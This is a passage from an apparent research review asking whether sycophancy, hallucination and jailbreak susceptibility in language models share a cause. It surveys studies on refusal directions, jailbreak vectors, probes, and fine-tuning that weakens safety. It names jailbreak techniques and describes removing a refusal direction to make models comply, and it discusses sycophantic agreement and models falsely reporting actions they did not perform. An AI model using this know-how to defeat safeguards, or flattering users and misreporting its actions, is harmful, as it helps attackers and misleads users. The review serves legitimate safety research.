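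Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each trait direction and the model's refusal direction, and found that it predicted the effects better than the trait's meaning did. Under prefix injection, attack success rose with directions that pointed away from refusal and fell with those that pointed toward it. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five models with at least seven billion parameters, but the 3B model showed no such relationship. Removing the part of a trait direction that overlapped with refusal reduced the side effect.

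The same overlap could explain the recovery under pressure. If the sycophancy feature points partly away from refusal, injecting it during training would push the model away from refusing, and the weights might compensate by learning a stronger push toward refusal. That extra push would remain after the injection stopped. If this is right, the model should also refuse plain requests more often, which happened in the 2B model at β = 10 but not in the 9B model. Wang and colleagues do not report how closely their features align with a refusal direction.

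Traits other than sycophancy also show larger effects under attack. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, but for some traits it raised success by more than 30 points when the request included an attack. A pressured request may be closer to the boundary between refusing and answering, so that any disturbance has more effect. The contrast between plain and pressured requests is therefore weaker evidence for a link specific to sycophancy than it first appears.

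A trait and its effect on safety can sometimes be separated. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for the part of a trait direction that weakened refusal and removed that part, while limiting changes to the trait and to harmless replies. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering with the original directions raised the average attack success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%. The corrected directions lowered it to 7.5% and kept most of the intended effect. The study tested corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, so nobody knows whether sycophancy can be separated in the same way. If it can, researchers could repeat the injection experiment with a corrected feature, and a recovery under pressure would then be much better evidence that reducing sycophancy caused it.

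### Tests in other models

The closest independent test agrees with the result for direct refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied preventative steering to three chat models and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy after training was 27.9% at the highest steering strength, compared with at least 89% without steering, but attack success on HarmBench, one of the three sets, rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. HarmBench attack success fell from 20% to 14% in Qwen2.5-7B and stayed at 48% in Qwen2.5-14B. In every model, attack success rose on at least one set of requests and fell on at least one other. The study did not add emotional pressure to the requests.

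A hallucination direction had much larger effects. Tang and colleagues trained the same models on hallucinated answers, with and without the direction:

| Model | HarmBench attack success without steering | HarmBench attack success at the highest strength | Hallucination score at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
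| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the drop in attack success occurred at low strengths, when the models still hallucinated almost as much as before, with scores above 96%. Less hallucination therefore cannot explain most of the improvement, and the result supports a common cause of hallucination and jailbreaks less than it first appears to. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers had damaged refusal and that the direction counteracted the damage. Each result comes from one run, and they report neither a comparison with a random direction nor how often the models refused harmless requests.

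Whether the effect is positive or negative may also depend on the method. When Mahmoud and colleagues steered an already trained Llama model away from hallucination, it gave more harmful answers. Neither team trained a model to admit ignorance about invented things and then tested it with jailbreaks. That experiment would test more directly whether learning not to accept invented things as real also protects a model against attacks.

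Making models more sycophantic also seems to have little effect on whether they refuse direct harmful requests. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', but they refused harmful requests on AdvBench at similar rates. The study was later published in *Nature* (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026).

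This evidence is useful because the training rewrote only the style of ordinary conversations, whereas some of the sycophantic answers in the Qwen3.5 study may have been replies to harmful requests. The warm models were also least reliable when users expressed sadness, with an error rate 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. If eagerness to please weakens refusal under emotional pressure, the warm models should be especially likely to comply with harmful requests from users who sound distressed. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this.

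Training models to ignore irrelevant text, as Gautam and colleagues did, provides stronger evidence that sycophancy and jailbreaks are linked. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on jailbreaks, which cut attack success on the ClearHarm set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 98.1% to 73.1% on one benchmark and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. A separate training run aimed at sycophancy raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 89.2%.

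Gautam and colleagues found that training against either problem helped with the other, an effect that Irpan and colleagues did not test for. This result is compatible with the weak effect on direct refusal in the Qwen3.5 models, because a jailbreak, like a pressured request, adds text that a model can learn to disregard, while a plain harmful request does not.

A variant of this training can also make a model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it less helpful. Irpan and colleagues trained the model's activations on a prompt with irrelevant text to match its activations on the same prompt without that text. In Gemma 2 27B, attack success on ClearHarm fell from 71.3% to 13.5%, while the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before on both benchmarks.

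## Training models to comply more, then testing what else changes

Making models less sycophantic did little to improve their refusal of plain harmful requests. The opposite experiment is to train a model to comply more in one respect and test whether it also complies more in others. If a single tendency leads models both to accept false claims and to help with harmful requests, training that increases one behavior should increase the other.

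Developers routinely run part of this experiment when they retrain chat models on harmless tasks, and the retrained models often refuse less. It is harder to find out whether a stronger tendency to answer causes the drop in refusals.

### Harmless data that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, warned that this could accidentally undo safety training. Even common, harmless instruction datasets made models less safe, though harmful data did more damage.

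Later researchers found the same effect with narrower tasks and other kinds of models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes Gemma and Llama models that became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on specially selected harmless audio raised jailbreak success rates from single digits to as much as 87%.

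This result seems to fit the compliance hypothesis. A typical harmless dataset contains no refusals, so every example shows a request being answered, and a model could learn to answer every request. But retraining could also damage refusal without strengthening the model's tendency to comply.

Most of the proposed explanations are of the second kind. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, that it depends on a small part of the network, and that fine-tuned models drift back toward what they learned in pre-training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns harmful requests into refusals. None of these explanations requires a general tendency to comply.

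The maths result also suggests that fine-tuning damages refusal as a side effect. *RefusalGuard* fine-tuned models in a way that preserved the internal structure of refusal, and the models stayed much safer while still performing competitively on the maths problems. A model can therefore learn to answer maths problems without losing most of its ability to refuse. This doesn't rule out learned eagerness to comply, since protecting refusal might hold that eagerness in check.

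### The same tasks with different training objectives

A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks, then tested the models with five jailbreak prompts. One prompt included an instruction to begin with "Sure, I am happy to help!", a form of prefix injection, an attack whose success Wei and colleagues attributed to competing objectives.

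After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was about equally easy to jailbreak under all six training objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the success rate of jailbreak attacks had risen most under ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers. It rose more slowly under inoculation prompting, in which half of the training prompts explicitly asked for some bad behaviour. At 800,000 tokens, the inoculated model solved 73.5% of the maths problems, close to the score of the model with ordinary fine-tuning, and its attack success rate was 9.3%.

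Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that inoculation keeps a model from learning that it should answer every prompt. This would fit the compliance hypothesis well, but they did not measure such a tendency inside the models.

The evidence for inoculation prompting comes from the longer training runs. Averages over all training lengths are less consistent. On maths, attack success averaged 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.1% with inoculation prompting. On the other three tasks, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error.

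Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer, had the lowest average on maths, 6.8%. The rejected answers included unsafe ones, so the model received safety examples that ordinary fine-tuning lacked. These examples can't fully explain the low average, because a method that trained only on comparisons and also used them became about as vulnerable as ordinary fine-tuning in the longer runs.

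The researchers also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA. Scores stayed fairly stable for most objectives as training continued, while some of the models became easier to jailbreak. If fine-tuning had strengthened a common cause of false answers and jailbreaks, both should have become more frequent. The evidence is weak, though, because TruthfulQA does not test whether a model describes things that don't exist.

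### Neutral texts and texts based on a constitution

In *Constitutional Adapters* (2026), Lowet and Kurzeja provide a better way to distinguish eagerness from damage. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that attach to a model without changing its own weights. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the training text in two collections of about 18,000 documents each. One collection followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. The other followed a handbook on careful work that didn't cover values. Both contained advice conversations and stories about AI characters, but no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

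Lowet and Kurzeja trained each adapter three times and attached it to Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model. The table shows the average difference from the unmodified model across the three training runs.

| Measure | Unmodified model | With neutral adapter | With constitution adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: request put in the past tense | 35.2% | −20.9 points | −30.5 points |
| Attack success: request hidden in a coding task | 24.7% | +9.8 | −22.5 |
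| Attack success: request reworded and nested in another task | 23.6% | +22.5 | −21.2 |
| Attack success: template that tells the model to reverse its refusal | 56.0% | +39.6 | −53.4 |
| Refusal of harmless requests: XSTest | 5.0% | +3.8 | +17.0 |
| Refusal of harmless requests: OR-Bench-Hard | 76.4% | −17.6 | +3.7 |

The neutral adapter made three of the four attacks more successful. The exception was the past-tense attack, although steering vectors trained on the same neutral texts did make it more successful, by about 13 points. The adapter also made the model refuse fewer of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but sound toxic and are often refused.

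A further experiment makes it unlikely that the model had simply learned to comply from the neutral texts. Lowet and Kurzeja reversed the sign of the neutral adapter, so that it pushed the model the opposite way. The reversed adapter also weakened resistance to jailbreaks and raised compliance with harmless requests, whereas reversing a learned tendency to comply should have made the model more cautious. The steering vectors learned from the neutral texts also had a cosine similarity of about zero with the model's refusal direction.

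It seems that very different changes to a model can weaken refusal, and that a drop in refusal is therefore poor evidence of a stronger tendency to please users. The content of the training still matters, since the constitution adapter made the model more resistant. Part of that resistance may come from a lower threshold for refusing, because the model also refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest that contain alarming words.

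The same study also measured overcompliance. In simulated conversations, an auditing model played the user and another model scored Qwen's behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. The unmodified model scored 7.0 for deferring to users against its better judgment. That score fell by an average of 1.8 points with the neutral adapter and 3.2 with the constitution adapter. The unmodified model scored 8.6 for sycophantically supporting users' delusions, which fell by 1.7 points with the neutral adapter and 4.0 with the constitution adapter.

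The constitution texts reduced both jailbreak success and deference, but the neutral texts raised jailbreak success on most of the single-prompt attacks without making the model more deferential. A single tendency to comply doesn't easily explain both results. However, the audit used only ten scenarios for each behaviour, and the neutral adapter hardly changed how much harmful help the model gave in these conversations. The audit may therefore have missed some changes that appeared in the jailbreak tests. Effects were also somewhat smaller and more variable in the other three model families that Lowet and Kurzeja tested.

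### False acceptance and harmful help come apart

The most direct evidence comes from models that have lost their safeguards. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with three altered versions of each, here called A, B and C. They measured how often each version complied with harmful requests and how often it accepted invented things as real.

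They then gave version C another 50 training steps that rewarded it for admitting when it couldn't do something or didn't have enough information. This training used only 16 prompts, covering unavailable tools, impossible actions, false premises and vague questions.

| Model | Version | False acceptance | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | original | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen | A | 96.8% | 67.3% |
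| Qwen | B | 75.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen | C | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| Qwen | C after the extra training | 78.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama | original | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama | A | 98.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama | B | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama | C | 97.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama | C after the extra training | 2.0% | 75.6% |

Version C at first seems to support a common cause. Harmful compliance rose by more than 50 points in both models, and false acceptance rose to nearly 100%. The models also produced false reports of completing actions they could not perform. General damage probably doesn't explain these changes, because version C solved about as many maths problems as the original models. Version A is harder to interpret because its replies were often confused and the Llama model's GSM8K score fell from 76.9% to 2.4%.

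The two failures had risen together, but the extra training reduced false acceptance far more than harmful compliance. In Llama, false acceptance fell by 95 points, to below its original level, while harmful compliance fell by only 5.1 points after rising 57.4. In Qwen, the extra training reversed about half of the rise in false acceptance but less than 2% of the rise in harmful compliance.

False acceptance changed a great deal after the extra training, while harmful compliance barely changed despite having plenty of room to fall. This counts against the idea that both failures simply reflect how readily a model answers. If the training had made the models less willing to answer in general, they should have given less harmful help too. The models may have become too hesitant about real but obscure things, which the false-acceptance test doesn't measure, but any such hesitation did not extend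 to harmful requests.

Version B of the Llama model shows the opposite pattern, with harmful compliance rising by 54.3 points while false acceptance fell slightly. The corresponding Qwen model became worse on both measures, although its false acceptance rose by only 14.7 points.

A shared training pressure could explain version C, because later training could then change one failure while barely changing the other. A single component that necessarily controls both failures does not fit the results.

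Kabir and Tiganj tested only two fairly small models and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the 5.1-point fall in Llama could be due to chance. The much larger fall in false acceptance is less likely to be. The models they studied also had altered weights, and may fail differently from an unaltered model given a jailbreak prompt.

### Could the extra training have patched a symptom?

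A defender of the common cause could reply that the extra training only treated a symptom. The model might have learned to give a stock reply when a prompt involves an unfamiliar name or an unavailable tool, while its underlying tendency to comply stayed as strong as before. This is plausible, since 16 prompts are unlikely to change how a model responds to requests in general. If the reply is right, the training's success doesn't show that overcompliance and jailbreak susceptibility have separate causes.

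Researchers can test this reply. If the tendency to comply survived, it should still show in kinds of overcompliance that the extra training did not cover. For instance, when a user doubts a correct answer, the model should still abandon it more often than the original model does. Researchers who had identified the supposed shared component could also check whether the extra training changed its activity or its effect on behaviour. Without such evidence, they could use the symptom explanation to explain away almost any failed prediction.

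Version B of the Llama model is harder to explain this way, because harmful compliance rose without any training to hold false acceptance down. A defender of the shared-cause claim would have to say that the alteration acted only on refusal, at a stage after the shared tendency takes effect. That is possible, since two failures can share one cause and each have others too. But it weakens the claim considerably, because a model could then be highly vulnerable to harmful requests without any increase in the shared tendency.

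A better objection is that version C is an unfair test of the benefit. An intact model has a working tendency to refuse that counteracts its eagerness to answer, so a modest reduction in eagerness might be enough to make it refuse. In version C, where the tendency to refuse has lost most of its influence, the same reduction might change nothing. To settle this, researchers would need to try jailbreak prompts on intact models that had received the extra training.

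Even if the symptom explanation is right, the result shows that a model can learn to stop accepting invented things while remaining almost as willing to give harmful help. Developers who see false acceptance fall would still need to measure attack success before concluding that the model has become safer.

### When invented help counts as a successful attack

Some apparent links between hallucination and jailbreaking may come from how judges score replies. A model that answers a harmful request with made-up instructions has complied, but may have given the attacker nothing usable. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many recorded jailbreaks are of this kind.

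Mei and colleagues had human experts review 200 replies, 110 of which turned out not to be actually harmful. The scoring method used with AdvBench wrongly marked 55 of those 110 as successful attacks, HarmBench's method marked 40, and their own stricter method, BabyBLUE, marked 11. Depending on the request, BabyBLUE checked whether a reply was coherent, whether its facts were right and whether any code worked.

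The scoring method can change an attack's measured success rate several-fold. For an automated attack on Llama 2 7B that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, AdvBench's method gave a success rate of 29%, HarmBench's 12% and BabyBLUE's 4%. Invented facts don't account for all of the difference, because Mei and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly, to include incoherent text and replies that argue against the harmful request.

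A loose judge, which counts any apparent compliance as a successful attack, can make jailbreak susceptibility and overcompliance seem to share a cause when they don't. Suppose a model complies with 100 harmful requests, giving accurate help in 60 cases and inventing answers in the rest. Training it to admit when it doesn't know something then stops the inventions but leaves the 60 accurate answers unchanged. The judge's count of successful attacks would fall from 100 to 60, although the model gives attackers as much real help as before. Amplifying a model's tendency to hallucinate could likewise raise the count without giving attackers any more real help.

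Kabir and Tiganj's figures are more reliable because they include a separate count of only the harmful replies that passed a validity check. By this stricter count, the extra training lowered the share of requests that received harmful help from 56.2% to 54.4% in Qwen and from 66.4% to 60.9% in Llama. Llama's small drop in harmful compliance is therefore not due only to fewer invented answers, and most of its valid harmful help remained.

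## Whether refusal, harm recognition and agreement are represented separately

Kabir and Tiganj's extra training removed most of one model's false acceptance but almost none of its harmful help. This suggests two mechanisms, although the evidence is only behavioural. Researchers who record a model's activations can test more directly whether refusing, recognising harm and agreeing with the user depend on one internal direction or several.

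The question matters because a jailbreak can work in two ways. It may hide the harm, so that the model treats the request like any other. Or the model may recognise the harm and help anyway, because something has weakened its refusal. Only the second case resembles overcompliance, and making a model less eager to comply is likely to help much only in that case.

### What a direction measures

Since a direction is usually the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples, its meaning depends on how researchers sort the examples. Imagine a model with only two numbers per token, where the first tracks harm and the second tracks refusal:

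| Request | Harmful? | Refused? | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | (3, 3) |
| B | no | no | (0, 0) |
| C | yes | no | (3, 0) |
| D | no | yes | (0, 3) |

A researcher who has only requests A and B gets the same direction whether she sorts by harm or by refusal:

(3, 3) − (0, 0) = (3, 3)

With all four requests, the two ways of sorting give different directions:

harm: average of A and C − average of B and D = (3, 1.5) − (0, 1.5) = (3, 0)

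refusal: average of A and D − average of B and C = (1.5, 3) − (1.5, 0) = (0, 3)

These two directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero. Safety-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary data look like A and B. The mistakes, C and D, allow researchers to tell harm from refusal.

### The single refusal direction and its limits

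The best-known direction of this kind is the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues. Removing it was enough to make chat models answer harmful requests, with little damage to their other abilities.

Researchers can control refusal through the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, but this is weaker evidence about how the model comes to refuse. Separate judgments about harm, missing knowledge or unclear wording could all feed into that one direction, and a jailbreak could interfere with any of them. Because Arditi and colleagues sorted requests by harm, the direction might also represent harm itself.

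Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to test whether harm recognition and refusal are represented separately. They recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the markers that the chat format places between the instruction and the reply. These markers are the same for every request, but removing them lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from at least 98% to between 81% and 85% in the other two models.

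At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused had activations similar to those of harmless requests it answered. By the end of the markers that follow the instruction, activations were instead similar among requests the model refused and among requests it answered. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harm at first, and mainly the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

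Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals.

Since both directions can cause refusal, the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different answers. They described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as expected if the model now judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

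This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but some ambiguity remains because many refusals also begin with "No". If the refusal direction simply makes "No" more likely, it could hide a change in the model's judgment of harm. Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings of the question. Answers that suggest neither acceptance nor refusal, such as A and B, would remove the ambiguity.

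Their account also explains why, in a result they cite from Siu and colleagues, a direction computed by comparing refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones may not produce refusal effectively. In the four-request example, this comparison is A minus D, which gives (3, 0) and cancels refusal out.

### Hidden harm or weakened refusal

With a separate measure of harm, researchers can sort successful jailbreaks into the two kinds. Zhao and colleagues scored each prompt by comparing its activations x, at the last token of the instruction, with the averages for harmful and harmless requests:

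harm score = average over layers of [cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average)]

A positive score means that the prompt looks more like a harmful request than a harmless one. The researchers proposed the score as a safety filter, and its accuracy on successful attacks doubles as an estimate of how often the model still registered the harm:

| Model | Optimized nonsense suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template | Harmful request answered without a jailbreak |
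|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

The harm score almost always detected the harm in attacks with nonsense suffixes. It also detected the harm in template attacks on both Llama models, but it missed nearly half of the successful template attacks on Qwen2. The same attack can therefore work by weakening refusal in one model and by weakening harm recognition in another.

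In Llama 2, persuasion attacks hid the harm in a request more often than not. This gives some reason to doubt the compliance hypothesis, because attacks that use arguments and emotional appeals seem the most likely to exploit a model's tendency to please. However, these attacks rewrote the whole request, whereas the emotional endings that Wang and colleagues used left it intact, so the two may work differently.

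Zero is a convenient cut-off for the score, and the researchers acknowledge that the right one may lie elsewhere. Dangerous words may make some prompts score as harmful, but they can't be the whole explanation. The score correctly classified as harmless most of the harmless requests that the models had refused, including all of those for Llama 2 and 79% for Llama 3, even though these requests came from a benchmark of innocent questions full of alarming words.

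Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation, so this is not a clear case of a weakened refusal signal with intact harm recognition. If both signals survived, fine-tuning must have changed how the rest of the model uses them. This fits the explanations in which fine-tuning damages the last step from recognising harm to declining.

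### A vector that works against many jailbreaks

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism behind jailbreaks comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They compared each harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak:

jailbreak vector = average of (x with the jailbreak − x without it)

The request is the same on both sides, so its content largely cancels and the vector captures what the jailbreak adds. The researchers had 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They built a vector for each kind that worked reliably, using 282 pairs, and then subtracted it while the model processed attacks of the same and other kinds. They tested only attacks that had previously succeeded, so the success rate started at 100%.

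In four models that were easy to jailbreak, subtracting a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate of jailbreaks to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. Even a vector derived from nonsense suffixes worked against jailbreaks that used role-play or asked for a poem. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the success rate at 57% to 71%. Successful jailbreaks are evidently fragile, since random vectors stopped about a third of them, but jailbreak vectors stopped far more. Subtracting jailbreak vectors also worked against the few attacks that succeeded on three more robust Llama models.

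Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and removed that component from each jailbreak vector to see what the vectors had in common. The table shows average attack success with the full vector, the vector without that component, and a random vector.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
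| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

In the first three models, much of the protection came from the harmfulness part, though the remainder still protected better than a random vector. In MPT, the harmfulness part hardly mattered. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing the model's perception of harm, but that something else also contributes. If they are right, most of these attacks are the kind that hides harm, and they have less to do with overcompliance than their wording suggests.

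Zhao and colleagues dispute this reading. They list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' paper among studies that took activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues find that activations represent refusal rather than harm. If so, a jailbroken prompt could resemble a harmless one there because the model is about to answer both. Ball and colleagues validated their harmfulness direction by showing that it made models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would also do that. When they averaged activations over all the tokens in the prompt instead of using the end, the drop in perceived harm was smaller in every model except MPT.

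Attacks that caused larger drops were also not consistently more successful. The two that caused the largest drops, one that buries the request among distracting tasks and one that asks for a poem, were not the most successful. A role-play attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Qwen1.5 but caused a comparatively small drop.

Subtracting one jailbreak's vector may work against other jailbreaks only because every successful jailbreak ends with the model answering instead of refusing. Every vector would then contain a push away from refusal, and subtracting any of them would push the model back. The attacks would share an outcome but might reach it in different ways. Subtracting a vector might also make the model refuse harmless requests. Ball and colleagues do not report over-refusal, though they did test general knowledge, where Qwen1.5 lost up to 16 percentage points and the other models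 up to five. They also left out the clearest examples of mismatched generalization, which are attacks written in Base64 and ROT13 (a simple letter-substitution code).

### Predicting which attacks will succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five models with three to eight billion parameters, then trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed.

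On types of attack seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then withheld one of the ten most successful attacks, trained the probes on the rest and tested them on the withheld one. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and some probes did worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model, which the paper describes as lacking safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results. The researchers infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

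That inference is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't require it. Some attacks succeed far more often than others on a given model, so a probe can predict success well by identifying which attack was used. This doesn't help with an attack that was absent from its training data, even if all the attacks ultimately act on the same component. A probe also has to separate successes from failures among prompts that all contain a jailbreak, which is harder than pushing the model toward refusal, as the jailbreak vectors did. Several kinds of prompt feature could feed into one refusal direction, in which case both studies' findings would be correct, each for a different part of the process.

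Kirch and colleagues also claim that the important features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction captures them. They base this partly on steering experiments, in which changes guided by non-linear probes altered compliance more, and more reliably, than changes guided by linear ones. The advantage for prediction was slight. When trained on one layer and tested on another, the better type of non-linear probe beat the linear one by an average of 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The steering result is therefore the stronger reason to qualify the single-direction view. Even if removing one direction is enough to break refusal, jailbreaks may depend on more complicated patterns before that point.

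### The same attack under different instructions

A direction may better predict an attack's success when the attack stays the same and only the surrounding instructions change. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven models ordinary system prompts that assigned a personality, then tested them with fixed attacks. A conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. Without an attack, no model gave harmful help under any of these prompts.

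For Llama 2 13B, a linear probe trained on 300 attempts (50 requests, each tried under the default setting and five personalities) distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of up to 0.976. Each setting's average position along the probe's axis had a correlation of 0.94 with its attack success rate. On 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor, the AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61.

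The axis therefore predicts jailbreak success well and partly generalises, although the first correlation rests on only six settings. It may not be a refusal direction. Park and colleagues call it refusal-related, but they trained it directly on jailbreak outcomes and say they have not established that it plays a causal role. A probe trained to predict success might pick up weakened refusal, harm hidden from the model, or how well the model understood the attack.

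The personalities offer a rough test of the compliance hypothesis, though the study was not designed as one. If eagerness to please drove jailbreaks, attacks should have succeeded most often with an agreeable personality, but in Llama 2 13B they succeeded least often. Attack success was 6% with the original agreeable prompt, compared with 14% by default and 38% for openness. Across ten paraphrases, agreeableness averaged 18%, still the lowest of the five personalities. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the effects of each personality varied greatly between models and attacks, and an agreeable character may care about other people as well as the user.

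### Agreement comes apart as well

If models have a single tendency to comply, it should at least underlie the different forms of sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using arithmetic and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew. They counted it as sycophantic agreement when the model repeated a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, and as genuine agreement when it repeated a correct one. Telling the user how brilliant they are counted as sycophantic praise, whatever the answer.

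The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour from examples with and without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Steering appeared to confirm the separation. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, but changed neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0 point on average. Smaller Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

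For the two kinds of agreement, though, this test had little chance of failing. The unmodified model answered almost everything correctly, so it already agreed with every true claim and with almost no false ones. If the model had only one direction for agreement of any kind, adding it would raise only agreement with false claims, and subtracting it would lower only agreement with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one, so a single direction would have looked like two.

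The TruthfulQA test avoids most of this problem. Before steering, the model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time and with true claims only 6.2% of the time, so both rates had room to rise. Steering toward sycophantic agreement still affected that behavior about 4.5 times as much as it affected genuine agreement. The separation is therefore probably real, but less sharp than the controlled experiment suggests. The evidence on praise is stronger because the ceiling doesn't affect it.

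Praise and agreement are separate, so a model that has learned to flatter less may still accept a user's false claims. This limits what Wang and colleagues' training experiment can show.

### When a sycophancy direction suppresses agreement in general

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows how easily a researcher can mislabel a direction. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B both sides of each topic, for instance that cats are better than dogs and, separately, that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is following the user. On topics like this, Llama-3-8B agreed 93% of the time.

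He then computed a direction in the usual way, by subtracting activations before agreement from activations before disagreement, and added it while the model ran. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides. Agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% (another passage in the paper gives 20%), so the supposed sycophancy direction partly represented disagreement in general.

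A standard evaluation with only false claims would have missed this harmful side effect, because the model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat in the first place. The side effect also depended on the prompt. The main tests asked the model to talk like a friend. At half the steering strength, agreement with correct statements fell by only 3% with that prompt, but from 100% to 70% with a neutral one. Under the neutral prompt there was also hardly any sycophancy to remove, since the model agreed with only 5% of the statements on the same topics.

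Both studies can be right if the directions came from different comparisons. Suppose that sycophantic and genuine agreement have perpendicular directions s and g of equal length, and that half of a researcher's examples of agreement are of each kind. Subtracting the disagreements then gives roughly:

(s + g) / 2

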